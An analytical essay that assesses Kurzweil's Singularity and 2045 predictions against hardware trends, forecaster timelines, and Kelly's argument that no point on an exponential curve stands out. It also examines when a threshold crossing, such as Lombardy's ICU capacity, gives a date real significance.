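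He also says in the 2024 book that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". The hardware trend makes that hard to accept. If the computing power that $1,000 buys started at the 8-bit figure and doubled every 1.7 years, it would reach 10¹⁶ cps, his later estimate for one brain, at about the end of 2035. It would not reach 10²⁶ cps, which he expected by the mid-2040s, until about 2092, or about 2080 with the fastest growth in the confidence interval. Reaching 10²⁶ cps by 2045 would require a doubling every six months from now on.

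The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005 and reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*. "Postponed" is a good description for computing per dollar, which has kept growing but has fallen behind Kurzweil's dates.

Higher spending has made up some of the difference. Kurzweil assumed that spending would rise tenfold in 25 years. Spending on AI chips alone rose fivefold in two years, from about $39 billion in 2023 to $196 billion in 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly figures. At the rate of the last quarter of 2025, buyers were adding enough capacity each year for roughly 4 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second, or 1/2,400 of Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains.

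According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year. If that continued, a year's production would match the computing power of all human brains in about 2034, close to the early 2030s that Kurzweil predicted. But performance per dollar is growing 49 per cent a year, so spending on the chips would have to reach about $19 trillion a year by then, more than half of the present output of the United States. Producing a billion times the computing power of all human brains in a year, the last of Kurzweil's hardware milestones, would take another 23 years at the same pace. Spending would exceed the output of the whole world long before that, so although more spending can bring the first milestone forward, reaching the last depends on how fast the price of computing falls.

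### From computing power to intelligence

Kurzweil thought the best way to get the software for an intelligent machine was to copy the brain, and he never claimed that fast hardware would be enough. He expected researchers to start by slicing and scanning a frozen brain, recording every neuron and connection. By 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the capillaries of living brains and scan them from the inside. In his talk on the singularity, he predicted that computers would follow designs learned "largely by understanding how the brain works".

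In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil described another route that he thought less compelling. Engineers could train large neural networks, combined with other methods, to understand language and learn from written documents. He expected computers to read on their own by the 2010s, and people could then have them read "all of the world's literature".

AI developers mostly took that second route. The New Republic's *The Prophet* traces systems like ChatGPT to "connectionist" designs of the 1950s and 1960s, in which intelligence comes from a large web of simple connected units. The units are partly inspired by neurons, but ChatGPT's developers built it by training a network on an enormous amount of text, without scanning a brain. Kurzweil was partly right about how machines would learn, although he put more emphasis on brain scanning, which AI has hardly needed.

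In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made one of the best-known objections to Kurzweil's forecast. They argued that the study of the mind runs into a "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so understanding slows down however fast computers improve. Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be endlessly complicated because its design has to fit into the genome, which holds a modest amount of information.

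*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study of several fields cited by Fisher and Severini, suggests that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. Keeping up the same rate of progress would then require doubling research effort over each such period. That is a problem for Kurzweil's first premise, that better tools make the next improvement come sooner.

But Allen and Greaves's argument is about trying to understand cognition, and AI developers have avoided much of that work. They can train a network to do something without first having a theory of how people do it. The objection is therefore stronger against copying the brain than against the methods that led to current AI.

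Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argues that more computing power does not necessarily bring more intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) adapts an example from Vinge and says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence depends on years of experience and training as well as on the speed of neurons, and Walsh doubts that a faster processor can replace that experience and training.

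This is right for a fixed program, which gives the same answers sooner on a faster computer. But extra computing power can also be used for training, which changes what the program can do. Walsh himself noted in 2016 that speech recognition and computer vision had improved largely because of bigger networks and more data, which needed more computing. Epoch AI describes the recent history of AI as "dominated by scale", and finds that the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020.

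Kurzweil was right that a large increase in computing would go with a large increase in what machines can do, but most of the increase came from outside his trend in performance per dollar. The cost of training has been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, and performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. On a log scale, better performance per dollar accounts for about a quarter of the fivefold annual growth in training compute, and developers got most of the rest by spending more. His model of a thousand-dollar computer that gradually catches up with a brain doesn't describe companies that buy chips by the hundred thousand to train one system.

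Software has also improved much faster than his calculation required. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected the prices of running language models on standard tests and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten each year. Most of a fall that steep must come from causes other than cheaper chips, such as smaller models that do the same work. They also warn that much of the progress on difficult tests came from models that cost more to run, so rising scores overstate the gain in ability per dollar.

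These results weaken the connection between Kurzweil's curve and his dates. Computing power per dollar is eight to ten years behind his formula, yet AI has advanced rapidly because of spending and software that the formula doesn't include. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, it will lend little support to the curve behind his 2045 date, because it will have arrived without the cheap hardware he thought it would need.

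Walsh's other arguments are about what happens after machines surpass human intelligence. In 2016, he expected this to happen within 30 or 40 years, so he agrees with Kurzweil about more than his title suggests. But he doubts that the machines would then improve themselves exponentially.

One of his reasons is that doing a task well is different from being able to get better at it. A program that learns to recognise speech has not learned how to design a better learning program. In 2016 he added that people had made every improvement to deep learning, the method behind most recent AI. That was fair then but is now out of date, because developers use AI systems to write and test much of the code for later ones, although people still choose the goals and judge the results. The distinction still matters because Kurzweil's account of the singularity needs machines that can do the whole job of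 improving AI.

Walsh also argues that improvements may get smaller. Suppose the first redesign makes a machine half as intelligent again, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. Its intelligence, counting the starting level as 1, would approach

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{8} + \dots = 2$$

A machine could improve itself forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent, if the gains from each redesign shrank quickly enough. If each redesign instead added 50 per cent of the current level, ten of them would make it about 58 times as intelligent. Whether self-improvement leads to runaway growth therefore depends on how quickly the returns shrink.

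Growth in intelligence is difficult to measure, as Walsh points out, because the answer depends on the scale. Exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, while computing power for training has multiplied. This might mean that returns are diminishing, or only that each point represents a larger improvement than the last. Kurzweil's curve for computing power doesn't show how much intelligence each doubling adds.

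### Kurzweil's record and other people's dates

Kurzweil often cites his past success as a reason to trust his remaining dates. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, which gives his figure of 86 per cent.

Independent scores for Kurzweil's predictions are lower than his own. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, split the predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into separate statements and had volunteers judge them. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), the predictions for 2009 were about evenly divided between right and wrong, which Armstrong thought was good for a ten-year forecast. He repeated the exercise in 2020 with 34 volunteers, who judged more than half of 105 statements about 2019 plainly false.

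His dated predictions about hardware also become less accurate the further ahead they reach. In 2001 he said that supercomputers would match his estimate for one brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by 2010. China's Tianhe-2 passed that speed in 2013, about three years later than he predicted, using much more precise arithmetic than he had in mind. He also said that $1,000 would buy the same capacity around 2023. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of that capacity, using 8-bit arithmetic.

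The scores don't show whether 2029 is right, because a forecaster can be wrong about many gadgets and still be right about AI. Other forecasters' estimates are more useful for judging that date, as long as one checks which event each estimate refers to.

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, has two questions about when general AI will arrive. The easier one requires a single system that can pass a short typed Turing test, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn a video game, among other things. In July 2026 the forecasters' middle estimate for this was August 2028. The harder one requires a system that can pass a longer Turing test, with judges who are trying to identify the machine, and assemble a model car from instructions. The middle estimate for this was October 2032.

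The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a much stricter test. It asks a panel of experts when an AI will be better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put the chance of this happening before 2100 at 80 per cent. Assuming that it does, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on other questions. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

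| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, easier question | One system passes several tests, including a short Turing test | 2028 |
| Kurzweil | AI passes a demanding Turing test | 2029 |
| Metaculus, harder question | One system passes a long Turing test and builds a model car | 2032 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2047 |
| Panel of experts | The same | 2050 |
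| Walsh | AI surpasses human intelligence | 2046 to 2056 |
| Kurzweil | People expand their intelligence millions of times by merging with AI | 2045 |

2029 is now an ordinary forecast for AI passing a Turing test. But Kurzweil also expects AI to match people at nearly everything by about then, and the institute's panel gives dates about twenty years later for something similar. The panel's dates fall close to 2045, but they are for an event that Kurzweil expects well before the singularity. None of these groups has forecast a date for people merging with machines and becoming millions of times more intelligent, so their dates don't directly support 2045.

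Some people suspect that forecasters choose dates they would live to see. Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds to computers tended to expect the technology just before they would otherwise die. Kurzweil seems to fit this pattern because he hopes to live long enough for medicine to keep him alive indefinitely. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045.

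In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 dated predictions of human-level AI with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no tendency for the two to match. But more than a third of the forecasters expected AI 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction, regardless of when they made it. People who do this can keep AI's predicted arrival about twenty years away for decades. Kurzweil, by contrast, first gave his date for human-level AI in 1999, when it was 30 years away, and has not changed it since.

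## Why no point on an exponential curve stands out by its shape

Computing power per dollar has followed a plain exponential more closely than it has followed Kurzweil's accelerating formula. This matters for the argument about special dates because only exponential growth looks the same from every date. Kevin Kelly used this property to criticize Kurzweil in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay he posted on his blog, The Technium, in 2006 and again in 2026.

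### Kelly's argument

Aside from the charts, Kelly doubts that superintelligence would guarantee immortality and that people are intelligent enough to start a chain of ever more intelligent machines. He points out that a chimp is hundreds of times smarter than an ant but can't make a mind smarter than its own. Kurzweil replied that chimps fall just short of what is needed to create technology, while people can already model parts of their own brains.

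The objection that gave the essay its title is about the curve. It has four steps:

1. Technology has grown exponentially for as long as anyone can trace it. Kelly accepts this from Kurzweil.
2. Moving along an exponential curve changes only its scale, because the growth rate is the same everywhere.
3. On a linear chart, the steep part therefore lies at the end, wherever the chart ends. On a log scale the line is straight and has no steep part.
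4. Anyone who takes the steep part for the singularity will find that it is near at whatever date the chart ends.

No point on an exponential curve stands out by its shape, so people could have announced a singularity in any century. Kelly expects that a chart drawn in 3006 will still show one approaching. He calls the singularity a phantom that appears whenever someone looks back at exponential growth.

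Kelly describes the slope at the end of the chart as infinite, but the slope of an exponential is always finite. He also says that exponential growth makes a straight line on a log-log plot, where both axes have log scales, but the line is straight only if the time axis has an ordinary scale. Neither slip affects the four steps, although the second matters for a chart of historical milestones that he also criticises.

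The second step follows from the formula for exponential growth. If a quantity $Q$ has doubling time $T$, then $s$ years after any date $t$ it stands at

$$Q(t+s) = 2^{s/T} \, Q(t)$$

Moving forward $s$ years along an exponential curve multiplies every value by the same number, which depends on $s$ but not on the starting time $t$. Relabeling the vertical axis cancels out that multiplication. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every two years reaches 1,024 after twenty years and 1,048,576 after forty. Dividing the second twenty years' values by 1,024 gives the first twenty years' values again, so charts of the two periods would look identical without numbers on the axes.

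The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson had made the same point by 2005 in a comment on his own blog. He wrote that for almost any subject, the knee of the curve seems to lie in the recent past, with fairly flat history before it. If you plot the trend again five years later, the knee will have moved forward five years.

Philip Winston illustrated this in a 2010 post, *The Singularity is Always Steep*, and Kelly added the pictures to his own essay. In the first, the curve turns almost vertical about thirty years ahead. Winston then extended the chart by ten years. The point at the top of the steep part now lay on the flat part, and a new steep part followed it. His quantity doubles every year, so ten years multiply it by 1,024. On a chart ten centimetres high, the old peak drops to about a tenth of a millimetre.

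### Where the knee falls

A short calculation shows why the knee stays the same distance from the end of the chart. One reasonable definition of the knee is the point where the line climbs at 45 degrees, after which it rises faster than it moves right.

Take a square chart that covers $L$ years and whose vertical axis runs from zero to the final value. Let $k$ be the growth rate in continuous form, which is $\ln 2$ (about 0.693) divided by the doubling time. At $\tau$ years before the right edge, the line's height is a fraction $e^{-k\tau}$ of the chart's height. Its slope on the page is then

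$$\text{slope} = kL \, e^{-k\tau}$$

A line at 45 degrees has a slope of 1, so the knee lies at

$$\tau = \frac{\ln(kL)}{k}$$

The answer does not depend on the chart's end date or the final value. With a two-year doubling time, $k$ is 0.347. On a 50-year chart $kL$ is 17.3, which puts the knee 8.2 years before the end. A chart ending at the start of 2005 has its knee in late 1996, and one ending at the start of 2045 has it in late 2036. In both cases the quantity at the knee is about 6 per cent of its final value, and the line is rising at an angle of about 87 degrees when it reaches the end of the chart.

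The choice of chart does affect the answer, as these examples with the same two-year doubling time show:

| Years covered | Shape of chart | Knee, in years before the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Square | None |
| 10 | Square | 3.6 |
| 50 | Square | 8.2 |
| 50 | Widescreen (16:9) | 6.6 |
| 100 | Square | 10.2 |

The knee on a square chart is the point where the curve reaches 45 degrees. Doubling the number of years shown moves the knee back by one doubling time. If the chart covers less than about 1.4 doubling times, the curve never gets that steep and has no knee. Kurzweil noted in 2005 that an exponential looks straight over a short enough period. He thought this was why even experts tend to assume that the current pace of change will continue.

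Changing the vertical scale also moves the knee. Modis, the physicist who favours S-curves, drew four sections of one exponential with the vertical scale expanded. The apparent knee moved from time 70 in the first section to time 7 in the last. He pointed out that an S-curve does have a landmark, because its midpoint stays in the same place on every chart.

Another approach is to define the knee as the point where the curve bends most sharply. Mathematicians measure the sharpness of a bend by its curvature. For an exponential with slope $m$, the curvature is

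$$\kappa = \frac{k m}{(1 + m^2)^{3/2}}$$

The curve bends most sharply where its slope $m$ satisfies $1 + m^2 = 3m^2$, which gives $m = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. But the slope depends on the units. If computing power is growing by 0.71 calculations per second per year, it is growing by only 0.00071 when measured in thousands of calculations per second. In those units, the slope must grow a thousandfold to reach 0.71, which takes ten more doublings, or about twenty years. Measuring time in months instead of years moves the sharpest bend about seven years later.

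These dates are not meaningful, because nothing determines how many calculations per second on one axis are equivalent to one year on the other. Using the square chart's dimensions as units doesn't help, because the sharpest bend then comes half a doubling time before the 45-degree point, so it also moves whenever the end of the chart does.

The shape doesn't even show how fast the quantity is growing. A post by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. The balance grows exponentially, but the owner never experiences a "wealth explosion". The balance doubles about every 70 years, so a chart of it over about 1,740 years, or 25 doublings, would have exactly the same line as a chart of a quantity that doubles every two years for 50 years. The knee in the savings chart would come about 290 years before the end. An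 exponential has a natural length of time, its doubling time, but no natural starting date.

### Kurzweil's knee

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that exponential growth starts slowly, but "beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive and profoundly transformative". He used the same words in the article *Reinventing humanity*. A chart in his book labels the knee, but its time axis runs from 0 to 10 without dates, and its "technology capability" axis runs from 0 to 160 without units. The label therefore marks a position on that drawing and doesn't correspond to any year.

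Kurzweil's two books also put the bend in different places. In 2005 he thought the world was beginning to reach the knee, but in 2024 he wrote that the steepening part had begun in the early 2020s. If we plot his figure for the growth in computing power per dollar between the two books on a linear chart ten centimetres high, the line in 2005 is less than a hundredth of a millimetre above the axis. The knee he saw in 2005 is now in the flat part, as we would expect from Jurvetson's remark.

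In his 2006 reply to Kelly, written between the two books, Kurzweil conceded that mathematically "an exponential looks the same everywhere". He also agreed that the singularity is not a discrete event, but maintained that growth becomes explosive once it reaches levels that transform the world. That defence is about levels, so it doesn't support his later claim that the curve itself started to steepen in the early 2020s. A pure exponential steepens continuously on a linear chart and is a straight line on a log scale, so there is no point at which it starts to steepen.

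### Facts that are true at every date

The same property explains some statistics that make the present sound extraordinary. If the yearly output of something has doubled every two years for a long time, the total ever produced also doubles every two years, so half of that total comes from the latest two years. For example, if output in successive two-year periods is 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, the total is 1,023, and the next period adds 1,024.

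More generally, the share of all output that comes from the latest $s$ years is

$$1 - 2^{-s/T}$$

If output doubles every two years, the last ten years account for 97 per cent of everything ever produced. That share doesn't depend on the date. If the growth began long before 1950 and lasts until 2045, the same claim is true in both years, so it can't show that the present is unusual.

In 2005, Kurzweil estimated that the twentieth century had achieved about as much as twenty years of progress at the 2000 rate, assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If the 1990s count as ten years of progress at the 2000 rate, the 1980s count as five, the 1970s as two and a half, and so on, which adds up to about twenty. The sum is the same for any hundred years in which the rate doubles every decade, including the century that will end in 2100.

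Kurzweil forecasts that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2000. By the same arithmetic, the twentieth century brought roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 1900, and Kurzweil doesn't call that a singularity. A thousandfold rise in the rate of progress is therefore not enough to make one, and he needs another reason to think the next such rise will be different.

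Other comparisons do depend on when they are made. In 2024, Kurzweil told his readers that they were probably closer to the singularity than to the publication of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. If the singularity comes in 2045, this has been true only since 2022, the midpoint. But the comparison assumes the 2045 date, so it isn't evidence for it.

### Two assumptions

Kelly's argument proves that no date on a pure exponential curve stands out by the curve's shape. If the chart looks the same in every year, its steep end is not evidence that a singularity is near or that it is far away. In the preface to the 2026 version, Kelly writes that the singularity "is always near, and never comes". But "never comes" doesn't follow from his argument, because a chart that would look the same with or without a coming singularity can't rule one out.

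The argument also assumes that growth is exactly exponential. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that exponential trends existed a thousand years ago but were so flat and slow that they looked like no trend at all. If the growth rate had always been the same, a chart drawn in the year 1000 would have ended just as steeply as one drawn now. If the growth rate was lower then, rescaling the charts can't remove the difference between the two dates. Kurzweil's 2001 formula describes growth whose rate rises over time.

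Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* points out that exponential and faster-than-exponential growth both rise steeply on an ordinary chart and are hard to tell apart, but only the faster kind curves upward on a log scale. Kurzweil's data on computing curved upward on a log scale in 2001 but not in his 2024 book, so Kelly's argument applies better to Kurzweil's current evidence than to the evidence he had when Kelly wrote the essay.

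The other assumption is that only the shape of the curve matters, and Kelly's own essay gives a reason to doubt it. His most important objection, he says, is that people living through a great transition cannot perceive it. He calls language and writing singularities "of sorts", but the people who acquired them experienced only gradual change. When he mentioned this to the technology investor Esther Dyson, she compared the experience to waking up, which a dreamer can understand only afterwards. Kelly expects another real transition, during which life will continue to seem ordinary. If he is right, the smoothness of a curve is not evidence against a profound change.

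When Kelly reposted the essay, a reader objected that the argument works for smooth exponentials but not for phase transitions. In a phase transition, such as water freezing, a system reorganises abruptly even though the quantity driving the change varies smoothly. Kelly agreed and admitted he had conflated the two ideas. He wrote that a phase transition could come "any day now", long before the singularity people expect from an intelligence explosion.

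## How a date can matter on a smooth curve

In his reply to Kelly in May 2006, Kurzweil argued that what matters is the level a curve has reached, not its shape.

Kurzweil repeated that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, not a point of infinity. The comparison helps his case more than he explained. The speed a rocket needs to escape a black hole rises smoothly as the rocket approaches, and nothing in that curve marks the horizon. The horizon is where the escape speed reaches the speed of light, a limit that is the same for every black hole. He added that seeing past a horizon is difficult but perhaps not impossible, because Stephen Hawking had recently conceded that a black hole's radiation might carry information from inside. He thinks people can likewise say something meaningful about life after the singularity.

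### Two stretches of the same curve

Kurzweil's main example is the internet. The Arpanet, the American research network it grew from, went from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000 in one year, then to 40,000 and 80,000. Only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later, the internet went through the same three doublings, from 10 million computers to 80 million, and the effect on the world was far greater.

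Both stretches are three doublings long, so separate charts of them would look identical. But the first added 70,000 computers and the second added 70 million. When the first stretch ended in the late 1980s, the world had about five billion people, or one connected computer for every 60,000 or so. When the second ended in the late 1990s, it had about six billion people, or one connected computer for every 75. The significance of these numbers depends on the size of the population, which the shape of the curve doesn't show.

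More than the number of computers had changed in this example. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil noted that the World Wide Web had not existed ten years earlier. The web made the network useful to non-specialists, and it might have done so even if the network had been smaller. The example shows that equal growth can have unequal consequences, but not that size alone caused the difference. Kurzweil also doesn't say how many computers it took to change the world.

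### The date of a crossing

If we do know the level, we can calculate the date. Suppose a quantity stands at $Q_0$ at time $t_0$ and doubles every $T$ years. It reaches a level $L$ at

$$t^* = t_0 + T \log_2\!\left(\frac{L}{Q_0}\right)$$

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the starting value and the level. Growth from 10,000 computers to 10 million is a factor of 1,000, or just under ten doublings. At one doubling a year, that takes about ten years, which is the gap in Kurzweil's example.

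The choice of axis doesn't change this date. If we count computers in thousands, $L$ and $Q_0$ both become a thousand times smaller, so their ratio stays the same. If we switch from a linear scale to a log scale, the curve changes shape but still meets the line for $L$ on the same day.

An epidemic provides a real case. In early 2020, Lombardy in northern Italy had about 900 intensive-care beds, of which roughly half are free in a normal year. Supino, d'Onofrio and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of containment measures in the Italian outbreak of COVID-19*, tracked how quickly Covid patients filled them. Lombardy had its first such patient on 20 February and just over 100 by 1 March. In the Italian regions where intensive care never filled up, the researchers measured a growth rate of 0.213 a day, which is a doubling every 3.25 days. Starting from 100 patients on 1 March and using that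 doubling time, the formula gives these dates:

| Level | Doublings from 100 patients | Days | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 patients (half the beds) | 2.2 | 7.1 | 8 March |
| 900 patients (all the beds) | 3.2 | 10.3 | 11 March |
| 1,800 patients (twice the beds) | 4.2 | 13.6 | 14 March |

Covid patients filled about half the beds by 9 March, a day later than the formula predicted. Supino and colleagues found that they could predict the date from as few as the first four daily counts, by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the number of patients.

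The disease kept spreading in the same way after the beds ran out. Deaths in Lombardy kept rising exponentially, while the number of patients in intensive care levelled off because there was nowhere to put more. But the next patient could no longer get the same treatment, even if they needed intensive care for some other reason.

Italian hospitals bought ventilators and postponed operations to free beds. Supino and colleagues call this a "linear response", too slow for exponential demand. On the figures above, adding fifty beds every day from 1 March would have delayed the shortage by only about two and a half days.

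A lockdown could slow the growth, but the researchers expected its effect on intensive care to take up to two weeks to appear. In two weeks, the number of patients would grow about twentyfold. To be sure of staying below 900, the government would have had to act when there were about 45, while the line on a linear chart was still close to the bottom. The dates that mattered most for policy therefore came before the curve looked steep. Other countries faced the same problem a little later. *Indications for healthcare surge capacity in European countries facing an exponential increase*, a study from March 2020, examined how close those countries were to the pressure on Italy's hospitals.

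### What a change of axes leaves alone

A crossing is one of several features people point to on a growth curve. Some of these features are facts about the growth, while others depend on how the chart is drawn.

| Feature | Same after a change of units? | Same on linear and log scales? |
|---|---|---|
| Date of crossing a fixed level | Yes | Yes |
| Order of events | Yes | Yes |
| Growth rate | Yes | Yes |
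| Knee, as the point of sharpest bend | No | No, the log chart is a straight line |
| Inflection of an S-curve | Yes | No, the log chart has no inflection |

The inflection of an S-curve is the point where it stops getting steeper and starts to flatten. Modis's claim that an S-curve has a fixed landmark is right for linear charts, where the inflection comes at half the ceiling. On a log scale, the slope is the proportional growth rate, which falls throughout a logistic curve, so the line bends downward along its whole length and has no inflection. But the choice of scale doesn't change the date when the quantity reaches half its ceiling.

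The two changes don't affect the growth rate either, but on an exponential curve it is the same every year, so it can't single one out. The order of events doesn't make any of their dates special, which leaves crossings as the only way for a date to matter.

A steadily rising curve reaches a new level on every date, so anyone who wants 2045 to be special can call the curve's height in that year a threshold. The date means something only if there is a reason for choosing that level that doesn't depend on the date.

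### How consequences depend on the level

Kelly and Kurzweil can agree on the whole curve and still disagree about 2045, because they can make different assumptions about how technology's consequences depend on its level.

If each doubling matters as much as the last, the consequences grow by the same amount in every doubling time, and no date stands out. If the consequences are instead proportional to the level, they grow exponentially too, and Kelly's argument applies to them as it does to the curve. A date stands out only if the consequences depend on some fixed level $L$.

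The change at that level doesn't have to be sudden. A simple formula for a gradual threshold gives the share of the full effect that has arrived when the quantity is $Q$:

$$C = \frac{Q}{Q + L}$$

Almost none of the effect has occurred when $Q$ is far below $L$, and half has occurred when $Q$ equals $L$. The next table shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, with $L$ set at 1,024.

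| Year | Level, and effects if proportional to it | Effects if each doubling adds 1 | Effects with a gradual threshold at 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 50% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 15 | 97% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 99.9% |

Only the last column has a special date, year 10, when half the effect has occurred. Moving the start of the chart or changing its scale would not change that date.

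Under this formula, the effect goes from 10 per cent to 90 per cent as the quantity rises from $L/9$ to $9L$, a factor of 81, or 6.3 doublings. In the Italian epidemic, that would take three weeks. For computing power per dollar, at its recent doubling time of 1.7 years, it would take about eleven years. A gradual threshold in computing could therefore justify a forecast of "around 2045", but hardly one of exactly 2045.

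There may also be many thresholds. If computers become good enough or cheap enough for one kind of work at one level, for another at twice that level, for a third at four times that level, and so on, then each doubling crosses one threshold. Every kind of work has its own date, but the total effect grows steadily, as if each doubling mattered equally. Kurzweil therefore needs either one threshold that matters far more than the rest or a large group of them close together.

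### Which levels count

Kurzweil's illustrations mix real thresholds with arbitrary ones. In 2001 he told the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The first half of the board takes about four billion grains, the yield of one large field. The emperor goes bankrupt in the second half. Kurzweil added that computers had doubled in performance slightly more than 32 times since the Second World War, which put them at about the middle of the board.

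The emperor's stock of rice sets a real threshold, though a thousand times as much rice would last him only ten more squares. The middle of the board is arbitrary, because a technology's position depends on where the counting starts. By Kurzweil's formula, computing power per dollar doubled 48 times between 1900 and 2000, so counting from 1900 would put it three-quarters of the way across the board by 2000.

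The capacity of a human brain is a better candidate, since it doesn't depend on the growth of computing. But Kurzweil's milestone is the year when $1,000 buys that capacity, and the $1,000 is a convention. If he had chosen a million dollars, the milestone would come ten doublings earlier, or 17 years at the recent pace. An employer would care more about whether a machine costs less than the person who does the job now, and the price at which it does varies by job.

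The billionfold ratio behind 2045 is even harder to defend as a threshold, because Kurzweil never identified anything that would change at a billion but not at a million. In Lombardy, by contrast, 900 patients mattered because of the number of beds.

In an online discussion of Kelly's essay from The Technium, one reader suggested a different threshold, the pace at which people can no longer absorb progress, even collectively. This is close to Kurzweil's own description of the singularity, and an exponential curve can reach it. If technology doubles every two years, the amount of new technology arriving each year also doubles every two years, so it must eventually exceed any fixed human capacity to absorb it. But that capacity isn't fixed if people can use the new tools to keep up, and nobody has measured it well enough to calculate a date.

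The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI has any threshold of this kind. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), they compare artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that the first bomb had worked, and its effects were immediate. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be as clear or its effects to be as quick. Companies have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work before a new ability affects the economy, a process that took decades for electricity and computing. They also expect useful automation to reach different industries at very different times.

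On this view, the thresholds are spread out and each is gradual, so no date should stand out. The evidence from electricity and computing is good, but it comes from technologies that couldn't help with their own adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they could be wrong about AI systems that can keep improving themselves. With such systems, progress in AI methods might speed up without limit and bring some sudden effects, even if most industries adopted AI slowly.

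In *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026), AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks people who predict a "phase change" to name the milestone that will trigger it and explain why. One of her examples is the full automation of AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil names a milestone, a factor of a billion, but doesn't explain why reaching it would trigger a phase change.

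Automated research would be an unusual threshold because crossing it could raise the growth rate as well as the consequences. If it did, the curve would no longer be a pure exponential, and Kelly's argument about its shape would no longer apply. Faster progress would also shorten the time between all later thresholds, which makes automated research a more plausible reason for many of them to bunch together than the growth of computing alone.

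In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), the business researchers Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argue that people and machines can't be placed on a single scale of intelligence, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. If they are right, there is no single date when machines pass humans, but there could still be a date for each task. Automating AI research would require only the abilities used in that research.

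### Whether people would notice

Even if a threshold is real, Kelly doubts that people would notice crossing it. On The Technium, he compares people to neurons joining up to form a mind. Each neuron would notice only that neurons were slowly gathering, because it can't perceive the mind they form. He makes the same point with a joke about cavemen round a fire, in which one announces that they are talking and another asks whether he has finished his bone.

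Kelly expects things to speed up in the next transition, but he thinks the speed will hide the more important change in "the rules of the game".

This doesn't conflict with Kurzweil's claim that the date is real, because a quantity can cross a threshold without anyone noticing, and historians can date the change later. Kelly's argument means that an ordinary-seeming year is poor evidence against such a change, but the argument alone gives no reason to think one has happened.

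His examples also make the transition look harder to notice than it may be. Language probably developed over so many generations that no one lived through the whole change, and a neuron has no memory of its own to compare with the present. Kurzweil predicts a change within a few decades, so many people could compare it with life before. People can also recognize some thresholds as they cross them, as doctors in Lombardy did when their hospital beds were full.

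Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kelly that people can identify AGI only afterwards, but for a different reason. Whether a system transforms the world depends partly on what people later do with it, so no test at its release could show whether it will.

Mark Pesce, a technology writer who knew Vinge, holds a view closer to Kelly's. His *Peri-Singular* (2026) describes people as living in a period of indefinite length, between a time when a singularity was unthinkable and a time when nobody will be able to imagine anything else. Pesce thinks the change will seem sudden only because a long preparation has finished. Vinge called him a "Gradualist" for expecting that long preparation, but Pesce still regards a singularity as inevitable.

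### A smooth curve past the event horizon

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made both Kelly's claim and something like Kurzweil's in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025). He wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and later that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve".

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus calls the essay self-contradictory and complains that Altman never defines the term. The second complaint is fair, but the essay's two statements are consistent. According to general relativity, someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing unusual at the event horizon. The horizon is special because there is no way back from it. Altman could likewise believe that AI has passed a point of no return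 without any break in the curve.

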